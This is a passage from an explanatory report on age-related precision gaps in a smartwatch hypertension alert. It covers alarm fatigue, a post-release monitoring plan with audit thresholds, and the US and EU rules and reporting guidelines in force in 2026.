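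Error rates probably do change, however. The FDA summary describes a two-year study covering six 30-day periods. Most people without hypertension who got an alert got it in the first month, and new false alarms tended to become less frequent after that. True alerts may become less frequent too, because the watch has already missed the remaining cases. Precision could rise or fall, so it makes sense to record first alerts separately from later ones.

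Software updates are another source of change, since the FDA clearance lets Apple release a new version that performs no worse than the original. Apple has to lock each version before release, so the model can't keep learning while people use it. An overall comparison with the original can miss a change in one age group. If 30 per cent of the healthy people in a test were aged 60 or over, their false positive rate could rise by 7 points while everyone else's fell by 3, and the overall rate would stay the same. The summary mentions demographic requirements for these tests but gives no pass mark for any age group.

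A fault that affects every age group can reduce precision most in the group where it is already lowest. Suppose a new sensor raised the watch's false positive rate from 7.7 to 12 per cent at every age. Precision would fall by 11 points, to 36 per cent, for people under 30, and by 8 points, to 74 per cent, for those aged 60 or over. If the developers had little training data for the younger group, its error rates might also worsen more. These are reasons to monitor that group most closely, though the worst-served group may not always deteriorate first.

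### When people stop trusting alerts

People tend to respond less to alarms that are often false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students work on a task while responding to alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they ignored many true ones.

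Studies in hospitals and clinics have found similar results. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses and found that they responded more slowly when more alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same visit. Both studies are observational, and the second counted reminders rather than measuring how often they were wrong.

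If doctors behaved like Bliss's students, a gap in precision would cause a gap in detection. Assuming equal error rates, the watch flags 41 per cent of cases at every age. If doctors acted on a random 47 per cent of young people's alerts and 81 per cent of older people's, they would follow up only 19 per cent of cases among the young and 34 per cent among the old. Real doctors can examine a patient before deciding, so the loss should be smaller. Still, it is worth recording, for each age group, how often staff dismiss a flag and how often the flag was right.

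### A monitoring plan

For each flag, the health service or maker should record the patient's age band, the software version, whether the flag was a first alert, whether anyone followed it up, and what the reference test found. It should also record how many people in each band used the detector, which it needs to calculate the share flagged.

Records of human review can reveal problems that no one would otherwise see, even though reviewers' decisions aren't a perfect reference standard. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

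The plan also needs a minimum precision and a rule for acting on a decline. Suppose a service checks the latest 100 followed-up alerts for people under 30 every quarter, and investigates if fewer than 37 were correct. If precision is still 47 per cent, about 2 per cent of checks will lead to an investigation. If precision has dropped to 33 per cent, about 75 per cent will. With only 25 alerts and an investigation if fewer than eight were correct, the chance of detecting the same drop would be 38 per cent. Small services may therefore need to pool their records.

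Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With four age bands and four checks a year, the service has about a one-in-four chance of at least one needless investigation annually. When an alarm occurs, the service should therefore first look for a cause, such as a new software version or a change in who comes for follow-up. A cumulative sum chart, which updates a running total after each result, can often detect a lasting decline sooner than a quarterly check.

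Suspending the detector for an age group is a bigger step, and the decision should depend on how much harm a false flag does. When the follow-up is a cuff measurement, a service might wait until the whole confidence interval for PPV is below the 20 per cent minimum, which with 100 alerts would mean that 12 or fewer were correct. When the follow-up is an invasive test, it would be safer to use the detector only while the whole interval is above the minimum.

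PPV doesn't count missed cases, so the service also needs to give the reference test to a random sample of unflagged people in each age band. The table shows how three changes would affect the results for wearers aged 60 or over.

| What has changed | Share flagged | PPV | Unflagged people with hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 81% | 34% |
| The watch sends half as many alerts, both true and false | 11% | 81% | 40% |
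| Prevalence falls from 45 to 30% | 18% | 70% | 21% |
| The false positive rate rises from 7.7 to 12% | 25% | 74% | 35% |

In the second row, the watch has lost half its sensitivity with no change in PPV. The earliest sign would be the drop in the share flagged, which costs nothing to monitor. The audit then helps show whether the watch is missing more cases or fewer people are ill. An audit of about 100 unflagged people would usually detect the change in the third row, but detecting the rise from 34 to 40 per cent in the second would take about 500.

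A smartwatch maker would have to invite randomly chosen wearers to use a blood pressure cuff, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. A clinic can run this audit more easily because it can measure patients who come in for other reasons. Anyone the audit finds to have hypertension benefits directly.

### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States, the most relevant anti-discrimination rule is 45 CFR 92.210, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Under this rule, hospitals, insurers and other organisations that run health programmes with HHS funding must not discriminate by age, among other characteristics, through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use such characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of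 discrimination from those tools.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it is a poor guide to precision gaps. It would cover CoDE-ACS, the heart attack score that takes age as an input, but not a detector that used only a pulse signal, even if the detector's precision gap were much larger. If Apple added age to its model, a clinic that relied on the alert could acquire a new duty, even though the change might make the alert more accurate at every age. The general ban on discrimination applies whether or not a tool takes age as an input.

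*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, says that the rule prescribes no particular steps. Whether an organisation's efforts are reasonable depends partly on its size and the information available to it. The letter suggests that organisations audit tools in real use and let staff override them. It also says that age is more likely than race to have a legitimate clinical purpose, and may not require extensive efforts to reduce risk. That is sensible for age as an input, but it gives hospitals little reason to check whether a tool works equally well at every age.

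These duties took effect in May 2025 and still apply. In October 2025, a court struck down only the parts of the regulations on gender identity, according to HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026). HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections on age. In July, it ended liability for unintended unequal effects under Title VI, which covers race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, confirms that the change is limited to Title VI. But LeadingAge also cites a presidential order to eliminate this kind of liability wherever possible, so HHS seems unlikely to pursue a hospital over an unintended precision gap between age groups.

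Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about predictive tools. Certified health-record software that offers such a tool currently has to give users 31 facts about it, including how its developers validated it and how well it performs. The federal office for health information technology (ONC) proposed to "fully remove" these disclosures, called AI model cards, in a rule that relaxes the certification programme. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) is the final version of that rule, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes the model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, the requirement ends on 28 December 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

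One of the office's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards. Nonalgorithmic replies that the cards' main readers were the hospital committees that buy and oversee such tools, and advises hospitals to require the same information in their contracts. A hospital concerned about a precision gap should also ask for the four counts in each age band.

The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that device makers report performance by subgroup, including age, and encourages them to plan for monitoring after release. When the FDA cleared the hypertension alert eight months later, it accepted sensitivity and specificity ratios for two broad age groups. The clearance also requires Apple to report adverse events, but a rise in false alarms among young users might never produce a reportable event.

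The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. Makers of high-risk systems must use sufficiently representative data, examine it for possible biases and monitor the system after release. Where appropriate, they must also state how the system performs for specific groups of people. As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The original Act set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.

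None of these American or European rules requires equal PPV across age groups, sets a maximum gap, or specifically requires makers to publish PPV by age.

### Reporting guidelines and published results

Guidelines for researchers ask for more detail about subgroups than the law does, but they don't specify which measure to use. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, asks for performance estimates with confidence intervals for key subgroups and a description of anything researchers did to make the model fairer. STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations on health data, asks dataset creators to document who is in their datasets, and developers to identify groups at risk of harm and compare performance between them.

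Matos and colleagues say that both guidelines treat fairness "with caution and minimal specificity", which they attribute to an incomplete understanding of fairness metrics. A paper could therefore follow TRIPOD+AI by reporting AUROC for patients under and over 60, without any predictive values.

Few makers publish results by age. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker and colleagues examined the public summaries of 903 devices. They found clinical performance studies for 505, of which 117 (23 per cent of the 505 and 13 per cent of all the devices) addressed age subgroups. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues found that 82 per cent of 692 devices had no published information about the ages of study participants. If any of the 117 devices resemble the hypertension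 alert, whose summary addresses age but gives only ratios, then fewer than 13 per cent have a published PPV by age.
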